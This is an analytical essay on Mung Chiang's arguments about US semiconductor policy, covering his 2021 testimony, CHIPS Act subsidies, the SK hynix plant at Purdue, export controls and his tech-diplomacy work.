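# Mung Chiang on US–China technology competition

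## Who Mung Chiang is and what he argues

Mung Chiang is a Chinese American electrical engineer and university president who argues that the United States must regain the lead in making semiconductors, the chips that run phones, cars, weapons and the data centres behind artificial intelligence. American companies still design many of the world's most advanced chips, but over three decades most of the manufacturing has moved to East Asia. Washington and Beijing both treat chips as a national security issue. The United States has restricted what companies may sell to China and has subsidised factories at home through the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. Chiang advised the US Secretary of State on science and technology in 2020 and later led Purdue University, in Indiana, while it sought a place in the revived industry. He has been president of Northwestern University since July 2026.

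He sums up what the country should do as "protect, promote, and partner". These stand for export controls (rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them), investment, and bringing friendly nations' technology to America.

### From networks to chips

Chiang comes from Tianjin, in northern China. He moved to Hong Kong with his family in 1988, when he was 11, and went to school there until he left for Stanford University in 1995. He received his doctorate from Stanford in 2003 and then spent fourteen years at Princeton University, specialising in communication networks. Northwestern University's *Mung Chiang named next president of Northwestern* lists network optimisation, the pricing of data, and "fog" networking, in which devices near the user do work that would otherwise go to a distant data centre. None of this work is on chipmaking, so Chiang talks about fabs, the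 factories that make chips, as an engineer from a neighbouring field and as an administrator. He takes his main figures from the industry.

Chiang came to Purdue as dean of engineering in 2017. In December 2019 he began a year's leave to serve as science and technology adviser to Mike Pompeo, Secretary of State in the first Trump administration. His work there involved 5G networks and chips. Northwestern University describes the post as nonpartisan and Chiang as the first engineer to hold it. In 2021 he founded the Center for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue, a think tank on technology and foreign policy. He was president of Purdue from January 2023 to June 2026. The House Select Committee on the CCP, in its *Letter to Dr. Mung Chiang (President of Purdue University)* (2025), challenged him over Chinese nationals in science and engineering programmes.

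Accounts differ on his role in the 2022 law. Northwestern credits him with helping to "design and implement" it. The Council on Competitiveness gives a more modest account in *President Mung Chiang on Competing in the Next Economy* (2023), in which Purdue took part in discussions of an earlier bill that grew into the act and joined trade groups in talks with Senator Todd Young of Indiana. The public record confirms at least that he argued for the money before Congress.

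### The testimony of December 2021

Chiang, then Purdue's executive vice president and engineering dean, testified before the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 2 December 2021. Congress had already created programmes to support chipmaking but had not funded them, and carmakers were idling plants because they lacked parts. The other witnesses were Ann Kelleher of Intel, Manish Bhatia of the memory maker Micron, and Michael Witherell of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. All four wanted more federal money for the field.

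In his written statement, *Ensuring American Leadership in Microelectronics*, Chiang (2021) called on the United States to reclaim global leadership in tools, materials processing, manufacturing and packaging. He devoted many of its six pages to training and to Purdue's degrees, laboratories and partnerships. He asked for help in upgrading university facilities such as Purdue's, and mentioned that he was technology adviser to the state of Indiana, which was trying to attract chip companies at the time. He was therefore describing the industry as an engineer while also requesting support for an institution that stood to gain. That interest doesn't make his description wrong, but it may help to explain why he dwelt on investment and said so little about export controls.

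The three verbs take up one short paragraph of Chiang's written statement. He left them out of his spoken remarks, which *Dean Chiang's Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives* (2021) prints alongside the written version. They came up at the hearing only because Representative Brian Babin of Texas had read the statement and asked about them.

### Five steps, unevenly held

Chiang divided the making of a chip into five steps and said, with varying precision, how the United States stood at each.

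1. Raw materials and gases, some of them rare. He saw significant dependence on foreign countries.
2. The hardware tools that go into a fab, some costing more than $100 million apiece. He credited American companies with leadership in certain tools.
3. Design, together with the software that engineers use for it. This was the strongest American position, covering all the software tools and many kinds of chip.
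4. Manufacturing. The American share of world fabrication had fallen to 12%, from 37% in 1990.
5. Assembly, testing and packaging, in which chips become usable components and go into phones, cars or fighter jets. He considered the country weak here too.

Chiang traces strength at the third step and weakness at the fourth to the same cause. A company can make the chips it designs or hire a foundry, which makes chips designed by others. Over thirty years, more and more American companies chose to be "fabless", meaning they own no factory. Each new customer gave the foundries more scale, practice and trust, which made it harder for companies to justify keeping their own factories. In the hearing transcript of the U.S. House of Representatives, Kelleher and Bhatia put more weight on cheaper labour and construction in Asia and on incentives from Asian governments. The explanations are compatible,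 though Chiang's suggests that matching those incentives would not by itself bring back the customers.

His view on tools is less clear. He said that the United States leads in some of them, but in the same document he said that it must reclaim leadership in developing them. At the hearing he named two toolmakers that work with Purdue, Applied Materials, which is American, and Tokyo Electron, which is Japanese. Kelleher, answering a question about foreign companies, discussed the Dutch company ASML. ASML is the only supplier of a kind of lithography machine that the most advanced fabs need, so building more fabs in the United States would not remove the dependence on it.

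Chiang told Babin that the numbers for packaging were "even more depressing" than those for manufacturing, but he gave no figures. Kelleher's evidence qualifies this a little. She said that Intel led in packaging and did its development work in the United States, while much of the rest of the industry's work took place in Asia. Packaging matters because engineers have nearly exhausted the gains from shrinking transistors, the tiny switches on a chip. One remaining way to raise performance is to connect several chips more closely, which the industry calls advanced packaging. Chiang put it first when he listed the research he wanted the government to fund.

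He also held that any nation that aims to control its destiny must lead in manufacturing. His own five steps are in tension with that claim, since Taiwan leads in manufacturing and still needs foreign machines, materials and design software. When Babin pressed him on the biggest threat to supply, Chiang fell back on a more defensible claim, that the whole chain must be secure, including rare-earth minerals. Bhatia told the committee that the industry relied heavily on China for those minerals.

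### Protect, promote, partner

"Protect" is the least developed of the three. Chiang equated it with export control but did not say which of the five steps the controls should cover, which countries they should target, or what he expected them to achieve.

By "promote," Chiang means investment. When a member asked how the country could foster more chip start-ups, he told the House committee that a new design can take hundreds of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars to mature, and that investors with quicker opportunities in software or artificial intelligence won't wait. He said public money would "restore" a free market balance without tipping it. This argument rests on investors' impatience and would hold to some extent even if China had no chip industry.

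In the testimony, "partner" means "on-shoring like-minded nations' technologies to America", or persuading their companies to build in the United States, rather than trading with allies or agreeing on common rules with them. Chiang has favoured that kind of cooperation elsewhere. He had to clarify what he meant because people usually take three P's to stand for public-private partnership. His main example was TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, which had announced in May 2020 that it would build a factory in Arizona. He also cited Samsung's investment in Texas and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek. He said such companies would create jobs and intellectual property in the United States, work with American companies and help to train students.

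Chiang applied all three verbs to the entire supply chain and never explained how they support one another, but the five steps allow a reasonable guess. Export controls work only where foreign buyers cannot easily find another supplier, which suggests design software and some of the tools. They do nothing for a country that lacks factories. Investment can pay for factories, but it cannot quickly buy the experience that foundries have built up over decades. A foreign company like TSMC brings that experience with it, and subsidies make its move cheaper. On this reading, the controls preserve an existing lead for a while, which gives the country time to repair the weak steps with the other two measures.

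The TSMC example supports only part of this. Chiang said that the Arizona project had grown in scale since its announcement and had set off an "avalanche" of moves by companies and governments, but he offered no evidence that the project caused those moves. TSMC also announced the project before Congress had funded any subsidy, which could mean that foreign companies will come without public money or that TSMC expected the money to follow.

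Some exchanges at the hearing also suggested that the three parts can work against each other. One member asked Kelleher and Bhatia how the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research centre that the new programmes were to fund, should deal with foreign companies. Kelleher wanted American companies to govern the centre. Bhatia accepted that foreign companies would have to take part in some areas but warned that in others their presence could create competitive problems for American ones. Partnering can therefore strengthen rivals of the companies that promotion is supposed to help. Later, Representative Carlos Gimenez of Florida pressed Kelleher on whether Intel planned new plants in China. She described China as part of Intel's world market and confirmed that she wanted the subsidies. A company in that position gains from promotion but may lose sales through protection. Nobody asked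 Chiang about either problem, and he didn't raise them.

By 2023 his emphasis had shifted further towards measures a university can carry out. In the Council on Competitiveness account of a talk he gave that summer, he again spoke of bringing production home and of human talent as perhaps the most important supply chain. He described agreements with Japanese and Indian partners and plans for imec, a Belgian chip research centre, to open a laboratory on Purdue's campus. The account does not mention export controls.

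### What he has written, and his words for the rivalry

Chiang's two general books, *Networked Life* (2012) and *The Power of Networks* (2016), are about networks. ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, lists no others in its biography, *Mung Chiang*. Baums and Butts wrote *Tech Cold War* (2025), a book on the geopolitics of technology.

His views on policy therefore have to come from shorter pieces, mostly testimony, lectures and university statements. In a letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, Chiang (2023) argued that generative AI's demand for chips made it more urgent to secure a domestic supply and to train and keep scientific talent. *Purdue President Mung Chiang Delivers Keynote Armstrong Memorial Lecture at Columbia EE* (Wang, 2024) reports a lecture on chips, national security and prosperity. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy (2025), as the centre he founded is now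 called, describes a forum on Capitol Hill where he spoke about Purdue's ties with foreign chip companies. On these occasions he was making a case, often to people with money or votes, and he rarely had to answer a critic.

Chiang wrote most about the rivalry itself in *The Era Of 'Tech Diplomacy' Is Here*, an essay published in *Forbes* on 7 July 2021. In the full text, which Purdue University reproduced as *The Era of Tech Diplomacy Is Here*, his first premise is that "technology must advance freedom". He wrote that new technology does not do this automatically, and that governments increasingly abuse it to suppress liberty, a practice he called "digital authoritarianism". He contrasted this with democracies, free enterprise, fair markets and "likeminded nations". A year later, Moorer (2022) quoted him in *At the Intersection of Technology and Foreign Policy* comparing technology to nuclear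 science, which can do good or harm.

Chiang does not name China or use the phrase "tech cold war" in the testimony, the *Forbes* essay or the 2023 letter. At the 2021 hearing, several members brought up China in connection with rare earths, a possible invasion of Taiwan and American factories on Chinese soil, but he avoided the word in his answers. It is usually clear which country he has in mind, but he uses the language of a coalition with shared values rather than naming an opponent.

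The essay and the testimony also rest on different arguments. The testimony argues that a country that cannot make chips is dangerously dependent on those that can, whoever they are. On that view, a drought in Taiwan would be a threat, and a Taiwanese factory in Arizona would be a remedy. The essay is concerned with what authoritarian governments do with technology, so it matters a great deal who owns a company and whose laws it obeys. "Partner" needs both arguments, because dependence explains why Chiang wants foreign factories in the United States and the appeal to values determines which foreigners may build them.

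## The case for investing in chipmaking and engineers

Chiang's case for public money starts from the gap between how many chips Americans use and how few they make. In his 2021 testimony, he wrote that the United States was the largest end-user of chips, with 47% of the global market, but had 12% of the world's fabrication, down from 37% in 1990.

That second number looks like a misreading. Two months before the hearing, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *New Report Highlights Strength of U.S. Semiconductor Industry and Continued Challenges* (2021) gave the American industry's market share as 47%, which measures what its companies sell, not what the country buys. With that correction, American companies sold nearly half of the world's chips while the country had about an eighth of the fabrication. They still depended on foreign factories, but mostly by choice, and they were doing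 well.

Chiang said that a fab for leading-edge chips, the most advanced kind, cost more than $10 billion, and that a single leading-edge design could cost $500 million. Few companies can risk that much. He expected demand for these chips to keep growing because cloud computing and artificial intelligence run on them.

Chiang emphasized leading-edge chips, but he acknowledged in his testimony that the shortages then in the news were in "legacy" chips, which are made with older technology. A new $10 billion fab for AI processors would have done little for a carmaker waiting for a cheap controller. Federal funding later favored leading-edge chips too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), about 59% of the award money went to leading-edge logic chips, 20% to leading-edge memory, and 10% to current and older generations.

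He has talked more about AI since then. In the 2023 talk to the Council on Competitiveness, he described semiconductors as the foundation of all computing, including AI. At a Washington conference in April 2024, he said the task was to identify "floors of self-sufficiency and winning spots" among partner countries, according to Purdue University's *Purdue, industry partners convene second CHIPS summit in D.C*. A floor is a minimum, so this aim is more modest than the manufacturing leadership he called for in 2021, and easier to defend. He did not name China on either occasion.

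### Talent as the "ultimate supply chain"

Chiang calls human talent the "ultimate supply chain" of the chip industry. A government can pay for a fab, but trained people have to run it, and he thought American universities were producing too few of them. Students saw microelectronics as an old field and went into machine learning or data science instead. He saw a shortage at every level from technicians to PhDs, and thought it was worst in defence work, which needs more US citizens.

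Chiang told Congress that the country would have to train at least 42,000 semiconductor engineers within five years. He gave no source, but the Semiconductor Industry Association and Oxford Economics' *Chipping In* (2021), published seven months earlier, uses the same number for the new chip jobs that a $50 billion federal programme would create, raising the workforce from 277,000 in 2020 to 319,000 by 2027. That figure covers jobs of every kind, not only engineering, in an industry where one in five workers had never attended college.

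If that was his source, he overstated the number of engineers. He also used an effect of the subsidy as a reason for it, since most of those jobs would exist only if Congress paid. The number is still a fair argument for training people while the fabs are being built, and it leaves out replacements for engineers who retire. But *Chipping In* was a study with a purpose, and Oxford Economics has since written that it gave policymakers "talking points" that helped the CHIPS Act pass.

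Chiang asked the government for larger educational programmes with hands-on and online training, many more scholarships and fellowships, research funding, and money to turn discoveries into products. Universities would be natural recipients of all four. In the same testimony he urged Congress to pass the Senate's competition bill, which contained $52 billion for the chip industry.

### Degrees, summits and a lecture

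Purdue had started on the first request before he made it. In autumn 2021 it announced a master's degree in semiconductors, an undergraduate minor and several online certificates. The courses cover design, manufacturing, the chemistry of the gases and supply logistics. According to Purdue University's *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion advanced packaging production facility*, by August 2026 more than 800 students were working towards a semiconductor certificate or concentration or taking part in SCALE, a training programme for defence chip work. That is about 2% of the 42,000, and it includes students on both short credentials and longer courses of study. Wang reports that Purdue aims to supply thousands of professionals over a decade.

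Purdue also hosted summits in Washington, the first two, in 2023 and 2024, with the Semiconductor Industry Association. At the first, in April 2023, Chiang shared a stage with Senator Young and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department was taking applications for the subsidies. Purdue University's *Purdue convenes CHIPS summit in D.C. with Sec. Raimondo and Sen. Young* quotes her calling the university's work "exactly what the United States needs to be doing". Purdue announced a $100 million plan for its chip laboratories the same week.

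In October 2024, Chiang gave a lecture at Columbia University titled "CHIPS: Execute for Success", reusing the summit's slogan. The abstract, in Columbia University's *EE Armstrong Memorial Lecture* (2024), presents Purdue's programmes as a source of lessons for other universities on talent, research and partnerships with companies. Congress had already settled whether to spend, so Chiang had moved on to explaining how universities could help spend the money well.

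Purdue gained from the policy Chiang had advocated, most of all from a factory next to the university. In November 2024, a consortium with Purdue as a lead academic member won a national competition to set up a chip manufacturing institute called SMART USA. In the Council on Competitiveness' *Welcome Address*, Chiang described how the CHIPS Act was supporting the university.

### The SK hynix plant

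SK hynix, a South Korean company, leads the world in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data quickly to an AI processor. Cai and Yang (2026) put its market share at 58%. In April 2024 it announced a $3.87 billion HBM packaging plant, with a research line, on 90 acres of the Purdue Research Park.

Indiana had been courting SK Hynix since early 2022 and brought Chiang into the effort that spring, when he was still dean. A few weeks after the CHIPS Act became law, he went to South Korea with the governor to make the pitch in person. The Indiana Lawyer's *How the SK Hynix project came together—and another fell apart* quotes him comparing the process to a "two-year tournament" in which Indiana reached the last four states. Purdue offered graduates, research partners and cheap land.

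The public support comes in several parts. The state and university figures below are from Indiana's economic development corporation (IEDC, 2024), and the federal figures are from Cai and Yang and the Congressional Research Service.

| Source | Form | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Tax rebates | up to $554.7 million |
| Indiana | Payments tied to performance | up to $80 million |
| Indiana | Infrastructure around the site | up to $45 million |
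| Indiana | Training and manufacturing grants | up to $6 million |
| Purdue and its foundation | Discounted land and services | about $60 million |
| Federal government | CHIPS Act grant | up to $458 million |
| Federal government | CHIPS Act loans | up to $500 million |
| Federal government | Investment tax credit | 35% of eligible costs |

Without the loans and the tax credit, this comes to about $1.2 billion. The state promised up to 800 jobs by the end of 2030, and Purdue now expects about 1,000 employees, so the cost is between $1.2 million and $1.5 million a job. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, lists an average wage of $65,000, so the lower figure equals about eighteen years of pay. The tax credit would add roughly $1.4 billion if the whole investment qualified. But Indiana pays most of its share only if SK hynix meets its targets. The company also expects about 7,000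 jobs when suppliers and other indirect employment are included, though outsiders can hardly check that number.

The company held its groundbreaking on 27 August 2026, about two months after Chiang left Purdue, and signed a research agreement with the university the same day. The cost has risen to more than $4 billion. SK hynix (2026) plans to start mass production in the second half of 2029, a year later than it first said.

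Chiang called the project "a monumental moment for completing the supply chain" of the American digital economy in Purdue University's *SK hynix announces semiconductor advanced packaging investment in Purdue Research Park* (2024). "Completing" is too strong, because the plant will stack and package memory chips that SK hynix still makes in Korea, as The Investor's *SK weighs further US expansion beyond Indiana* (2026) reports. The plant strengthens packaging, one of the areas in which he wanted the country to regain the lead, but a crisis that stopped shipments from Korea would soon leave it with nothing to package. In the same month SK hynix's board approved about $38 billion of investment through 2031, roughly two-thirds of it for fabs in South Korea.

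It is also hard to say what the federal money achieved here. It helped to pay for a foreign company's project that might have gone ahead anyway, since officials told The Indiana Lawyer that the deal did not depend on it. Purdue lost another project that did need the money. SkyWater, an American foundry, had planned to build a $1.8 billion plant near the campus, and Chiang had promoted the plant in 2023 as a "baby fab" within walking distance of the dormitories. SkyWater dropped the plan in 2024 after federal officials ruled that research facilities could not receive the subsidy.

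TSMC's project in Arizona, which Chiang cited as an example in 2021, is closer to what he meant by regaining manufacturing, because TSMC makes the chips themselves there. It is also far larger. The company has raised its planned American investment to $165 billion and has an award of up to $11.6 billion in grants and loans. It delayed production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. Its plan to bring some from Taiwan led to a dispute with Arizona's building unions, which the two sides settled in December 2023. TSMC also delayed the second fab, partly over doubts about the federal money, and later moved it up to 2027 because customers wanted AI chips. The Arizona project supports Chiang's point that a lack of people can hold up a fab, but the workers it lacked were specialist installers, and a semiconductor degree does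 not obviously train people for that job.

### The record by 2026

The American share of world fabrication capacity had fallen to about 10% by 2022, when the CHIPS Act passed. The Congressional Research Service was still using that figure in July 2026. Some subsidised projects will not finish until 2033, so the share is not yet a good measure of the policy's effect. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World* cites a forecast that American capacity will triple between 2022 and 2032. The country's share would rise by less, because other countries are also adding capacity.

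American companies' share of chip sales, by contrast, has risen. LaRocca (2026) reports in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* that they took 53.4% of the world market in 2025, their highest share since 1984. They did so before most of the new fabs had opened. This is a problem for Chiang's economic argument, because it suggests that a country can dominate chip sales without making most of the chips. His security argument still holds, because high sales would not protect the United States if foreign factories stopped production.

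By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements, but as of June 2026 there was no public record of final awards to them. Chip companies have announced more than $770 billion of investment in the United States since 2020, but some projects have been delayed. Intel has moved the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing market demand, and has said it may cancel the project if it cannot find more customers. Micron has delayed its first New York fab from 2028 to 2030.

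In March 2025 President Trump asked Congress to get rid of the act and argued that tariffs would work better. Congress kept it and raised the tax credit from 25% to 35%, though only for projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026. The government then converted Intel's award into a 9.9% stake in the company and released Intel from the original grant's construction milestones.

The industry association forecast in 2023 that 67,000 chip jobs, or 58% of the new ones, would go unfilled by 2030. Thirteen of the 19 companies received money set aside for training, but it totalled $293 million, or about 1% of the awards, which is very little if talent is the ultimate supply chain.

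### Objections to the policy

The critics here object to chip subsidies in general, and none names Chiang. Much of their case is about cost. Opportimes (2026) reports an estimate from the manufacturers' association NAM that building and running a fab has historically cost 30 to 50% more in the United States than in Asia. A grant can cover the extra construction cost, but the extra operating cost recurs every year. NAM itself warns that the expansion may not be viable unless American chipmakers keep their access to foreign markets and find more demand for chips made at home. Supporters can answer that tax credits have narrowed the gap and that fabs get cheaper to run with practice. They can also treat the remaining gap as an insurance premium against losing Asian supply, which no single customer has much reason to pay. I find that answer persuasive as a case for some domestic capacity, but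 it doesn't establish how much Congress should fund.

Even Howard Lutnick, who runs the programme as Raimondo's successor, has questioned the size of its awards. He told senators in June 2025 that an award of 4% or less of a project's value seemed "more appropriate". SK hynix's grant was about 12% of its originally planned investment. As of July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly cut.

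Subsidies also invite governments to bid against each other for the same plants. Stan (2026) reports in *SK Hynix breaks ground on a $4B memory packaging hub in Indiana* that Europe approved state aid for a similar packaging plant and then lost the plant. Chiang's reply that public money restores a balance has some force between countries, because Asian governments were paying first, but none between American states, because the nation is no safer with a plant in one state than in another. Indiana reportedly beat Arizona to the SK hynix plant with the largest incentive package its development agency had ever offered.

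It is harder to tell whether companies would have built without the money. In *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, a 2026 working paper cited by the Congressional Research Service, Erten and colleagues found that chip companies began hiring in expectation of subsidies as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed its bill. This supports the policy, since companies seem to have responded to the prospect of funding. It also means that a comparison starting in August 2022, when the act became law, would miss part of the effect. The finding doesn't settle whether TSMC would have built its Arizona fab without subsidies, because TSMC had announced the fab a year before the Senate vote.

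The forecasts of an engineer shortage come from employers, who benefit when the public pays to train their workers. The forecasts also don't show how many of the jobs companies could fill by raising pay. The industry already paid an average of $170,000 in 2020, but Chiang complained that students preferred other fields, and higher pay is one way to attract them. If Intel and Micron open their fabs years late, some students who trained for them will graduate before the jobs exist. The best reply is that engineers take years to train, so a company that starts recruiting only when its fab is ready will be too late. Defence employers have even less flexibility, because they can't hire from abroad for jobs reserved for citizens.

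## Export controls, trusted networks and alliances

Chiang has said far less about keeping chips from China than about making more of them in the United States. He endorsed export controls in his written testimony of December 2021, but only with the phrase "Protect through export control", and he is not known to have published any details since.

Chiang endorsed export controls as they stood in 2021, when the best-known target of American chip controls was Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. The Biden administration's sweeping controls on China's high-end chip industry came ten months after his four-word endorsement, within days of the publication of Chris Miller's history *Chip War*, according to Tufts University's *Faculty & Staff Media*. His endorsement doesn't show whether he supports those much wider rules or Washington's partial retreat from them.

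### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department keeps a list of goods, software and know-how that need a licence for export to certain destinations. Whether an AI chip needs one depends largely on its computing performance. The department can also restrict exports to a whole country or put a single company on the Entity List, in which case exporters may need a licence to supply that company with even ordinary goods. Officials can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

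American rules also reach chips made abroad. In May 2020 the government extended its controls to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American software or tools, which cut Huawei off from TSMC. The rule worked because advanced fabs everywhere depended on that software and those tools, which belong to the two steps of the supply chain where Chiang saw American leadership.

Companies can get around export controls in several ways, some of them legal. A chipmaker can design a weaker product for the restricted market, as Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, did with its H20. A buyer can order through a company in a third country. According to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026), American authorities suspect that many of the Nvidia chips bought by Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, ended up in China. Megaspeed, which bought more than $4.8 billion worth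 in about two years, denies this. Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres abroad instead of buying chips.

On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration moved to limit Chinese access to advanced chips through resale and renting. Companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, and data centres anywhere that use Nvidia chips need US government permission to rent computing power to Chinese customers. The Treasury and the White House wrote these rules, although Commerce usually handles chip exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that four agencies had pushed for months to blacklist Megaspeed while Commerce did nothing. He said the government already had all the powers it needed, which suggests that weak enforcement contributed at least as much to the earlier leaks as gaps in the law did.

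### Chiang's year at the State Department

Chiang's time in government shows his approach more fully than his testimony does. His responsibilities for 2020 covered artificial intelligence, 5G, energy infrastructure, cybersecurity for autonomous systems and "trusted microelectronic chips", according to Purdue University's *Purdue engineering dean to spend year in U.S. Department of State* (2019). He reported to Keith Krach, the undersecretary for economic growth, energy and the environment and a former chair of Purdue's board of trustees.

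Moorer credits Chiang with starting a technology working group for career diplomats, regional technology offices abroad and a series of roundtables on 5G and chips. By mid-2022 the first group of technology diplomats had gone out to "like-minded nations". These projects gave diplomats technical knowledge and contacts, but had little to do with deciding who could buy American chips, which was mainly the Commerce Department's job.

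After a State Department roundtable for technology chiefs, Barr (2020), in *Statement from Attorney General William P. Barr*, described an "urgent race" against China to build 5G networks around the world. He doubted that Open RAN, a way of combining mobile-network equipment from different suppliers, could solve the immediate problem. Barr did not mention Chiang, and it is only a guess that the roundtable was part of Chiang's series.

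### The Clean Network

Krach's main project that year was the Clean Network, a campaign to persuade governments and phone companies to keep Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese suppliers out of their systems. American officials argued that Chinese law could force these suppliers to hand over data. Huawei said its products were secure, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the campaign an American surveillance network.

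The campaign grew out of the Clean Path, a rule announced in April 2020 that required 5G traffic entering or leaving American diplomatic buildings to travel only over equipment from trusted suppliers. This gave phone companies that wanted to carry the traffic a commercial reason to avoid Huawei. In August, Secretary Pompeo extended the idea to carriers, app stores, apps, cloud services and undersea cables. ShareAmerica's *Expanded Clean Network initiative safeguards data* (2020), a US government account, presented the expansion as a way to protect citizens' privacy and companies' sensitive information. The State Department also asked governments to sign agreements and offered American financing for equipment from Nokia and Ericsson, Huawei's European rivals.

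The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Clean Network*, a promotional history of the campaign, groups the Clean Path with TSMC's agreement to build in Arizona and the rule that cut Huawei off from chips, all from the same spring. Chiang paired the TSMC agreement with the Huawei rule in his testimony nineteen months later. His formula looks much like a summary of what Krach's team had been doing, though he did not present it that way.

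The institute overstates the result when it calls the campaign the "first-ever defeat of China, Inc." and counts 60 member countries with two-thirds of the world's economic output. The count includes European countries that had only committed themselves to the EU's own 5G security guidelines, which did not ban Huawei, and several of them later let the company build less sensitive parts of their networks. In December 2021 Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser during the campaign, and the historian Arthur Herman wrote that only eight countries had joined the American ban on Huawei's 5G equipment, while more than 90 had signed up with Huawei. The campaign did have some successes, including Britain's ban on new Huawei 5G equipment and the decision by Canada's large phone companies to choose other suppliers.

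Chiang's role in the Clean Network is hard to determine. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy (2022) comes closest to giving him credit. It recounts that Krach recruited him and that "they deployed" the "Trust Principle", the set of democratic and commercial standards behind the Clean Network. But the institute never names him in its long timeline of the campaign, and in its biography of him it credits him with initiating the government's tech diplomacy programmes without mentioning the Clean Network. He worked on 5G for the man who ran the campaign, so he may well have contributed, but these accounts don't support calling him one of its architects.

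### Tech diplomacy at Purdue

Chiang and Krach continued to work together in Indiana, where the Purdue Research Foundation, a private nonprofit that supports the university, launched the Center for Tech Diplomacy in July 2021. Chiang was its founding director, and Krach chaired its advisory board. In the foundation's *Purdue Launches Nation's First Tech Tank Focused on Intersection of Technology* (2021), Chiang said the centre would bring engineering expertise to studies and events and teach foreign-policy staff about technology. It planned an opening event on chip supply, with Intel's chief executive as main speaker, and a year-long study of a global roadmap for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. An early start on 6G made sense because, during the 5G campaign, the United States had asked other countries to reject Huawei without having a comparable American supplier to offer.

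Chiang ran the centre for only a few months. Bonnie Glick, a former deputy head of the American foreign aid agency, became director in September 2021, and Chiang stayed on the board (Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, 2021). The centre relaunched under Krach's name in April 2022 as a tax-exempt nonprofit. In 2024 it opened a Tech Diplomacy Academy, which Chiang described as the way Purdue delivers on its promise of "advancing freedom through technology" (Business Wire).

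The institute calls itself nonpartisan and independent, but its launch announcements list no donors, which matters because it works closely with companies that have a stake in chip policy. It partnered with MediaTek to hold its July 2025 forum on Capitol Hill, where Nvidia, Intel, ASML and Tokyo Electron took part. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, spoke at the forum. Moolenaar called chips, AI and quantum computing the "backbone of national security, diplomacy, and global power". The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy (2025) reports that Chiang talked about Purdue's semiconductor degrees and its company partners, several of which attended. Its account includes no remarks from him on export controls, on which the congressmen and some of the companies had opposing interests.

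Krach's institute also describes a strategy to "decisively defeat" Beijing's plan for 5G, and Chiang does not write about China that way. When the institute relaunched in 2022, he contributed his usual line that technology must advance freedom. He co-founded the institute and has let it use his name, so he can't be entirely separated from its message, but its statements are not evidence of his own views.

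His own diplomacy at Purdue consisted mostly of agreements on training and research. In May 2023 the university signed one with the Indian government. On 23 June, during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's state visit, Purdue and the industry association SEMI hosted the first meeting of a US–India Semiconductor Collaborative, which brought together ministers, officials and companies such as Micron and Nvidia. India Education Diary's *Purdue University and SEMI convene semiconductor partnership meeting held* quotes Chiang on the chance of a "complementary and coordinated" partnership. Four days before the meeting, he had signed a renewed agreement with TSMC. Purdue University quotes him counting it as the university's fourth global partnership in less than two months, after those with Belgium, India and Japan. Purdue University's *Purdue signs tech-focused MOUs with Taiwan universities* describes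 another agreement, covering joint research, student exchanges and dual degrees.

These agreements broaden what Chiang meant by "partner" in 2021. Engineers trained in India may never work in an American fab. In Purdue University's *Purdue President Mung Chiang joins Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on trip*, an account of a visit to Costa Rica, he spoke of helping to "near-shore resilient supply chains to neighboring democracies". Spreading production among friendly countries is a different aim from bringing it back to the United States, and a more realistic one, because so many countries contribute to a single chip.

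Export controls can get in the way of such alliances. Brazil joined the Clean Network in November 2020 as its fiftieth member, and Singapore's main phone companies were on its list of trusted carriers. Six years later, the United States requires a licence to send advanced chips to either country. Both became suspected routes for chips to China, even though they had been willing to oppose Chinese network equipment, or at least to buy from other suppliers.

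### Do controls help China build its own chips?

An early form of this objection appeared in April 2020, while Chiang was at the State Department and weeks before the rule that cut off Huawei. ITIF's *A U.S. National Strategy for 5G and Future Wireless Innovation* (2020) warned that badly targeted restrictions could hurt American component suppliers and speed up China's technological independence. ITIF supported a ban on Chinese 5G equipment in American networks but opposed a ban on exports to Huawei. The equipment ban removes a possible security risk at home, but an export ban takes revenue from American companies and gives Huawei a reason to find or build replacements.

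Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, makes much the same case about AI chips. In prepared remarks to Congress, which ChinaTechNews (2026) summarised on 1 December, he cited 5G as a warning and argued that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market to grow in before it expanded abroad. Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, but he also accepted that national security should limit sales and that Americans should have first access to the best chips.

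Supporters of controls can reply that China was protecting Huawei from foreign competition in the 1990s, long before Washington restricted the company's supplies. Beijing would probably want its own chip industry even if American companies could sell freely. They can also point out that a chip sold today adds to China's computing power immediately, while the benefit of keeping Chinese customers dependent is uncertain. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May 2026 that China would copy advanced American chips and "leapfrog us".

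The evidence from 2026 supports the controls in the short run. Chinese buyers still rent Nvidia chips abroad or pay smugglers for them, which they would have little reason to do if Chinese chips were good and plentiful enough. The controls have not crippled the American industry either, and its share of world chip sales has risen. However, demand for AI chips elsewhere may have hidden the cost of lost Chinese sales, and evidence of smuggling does not measure how fast Huawei is improving.

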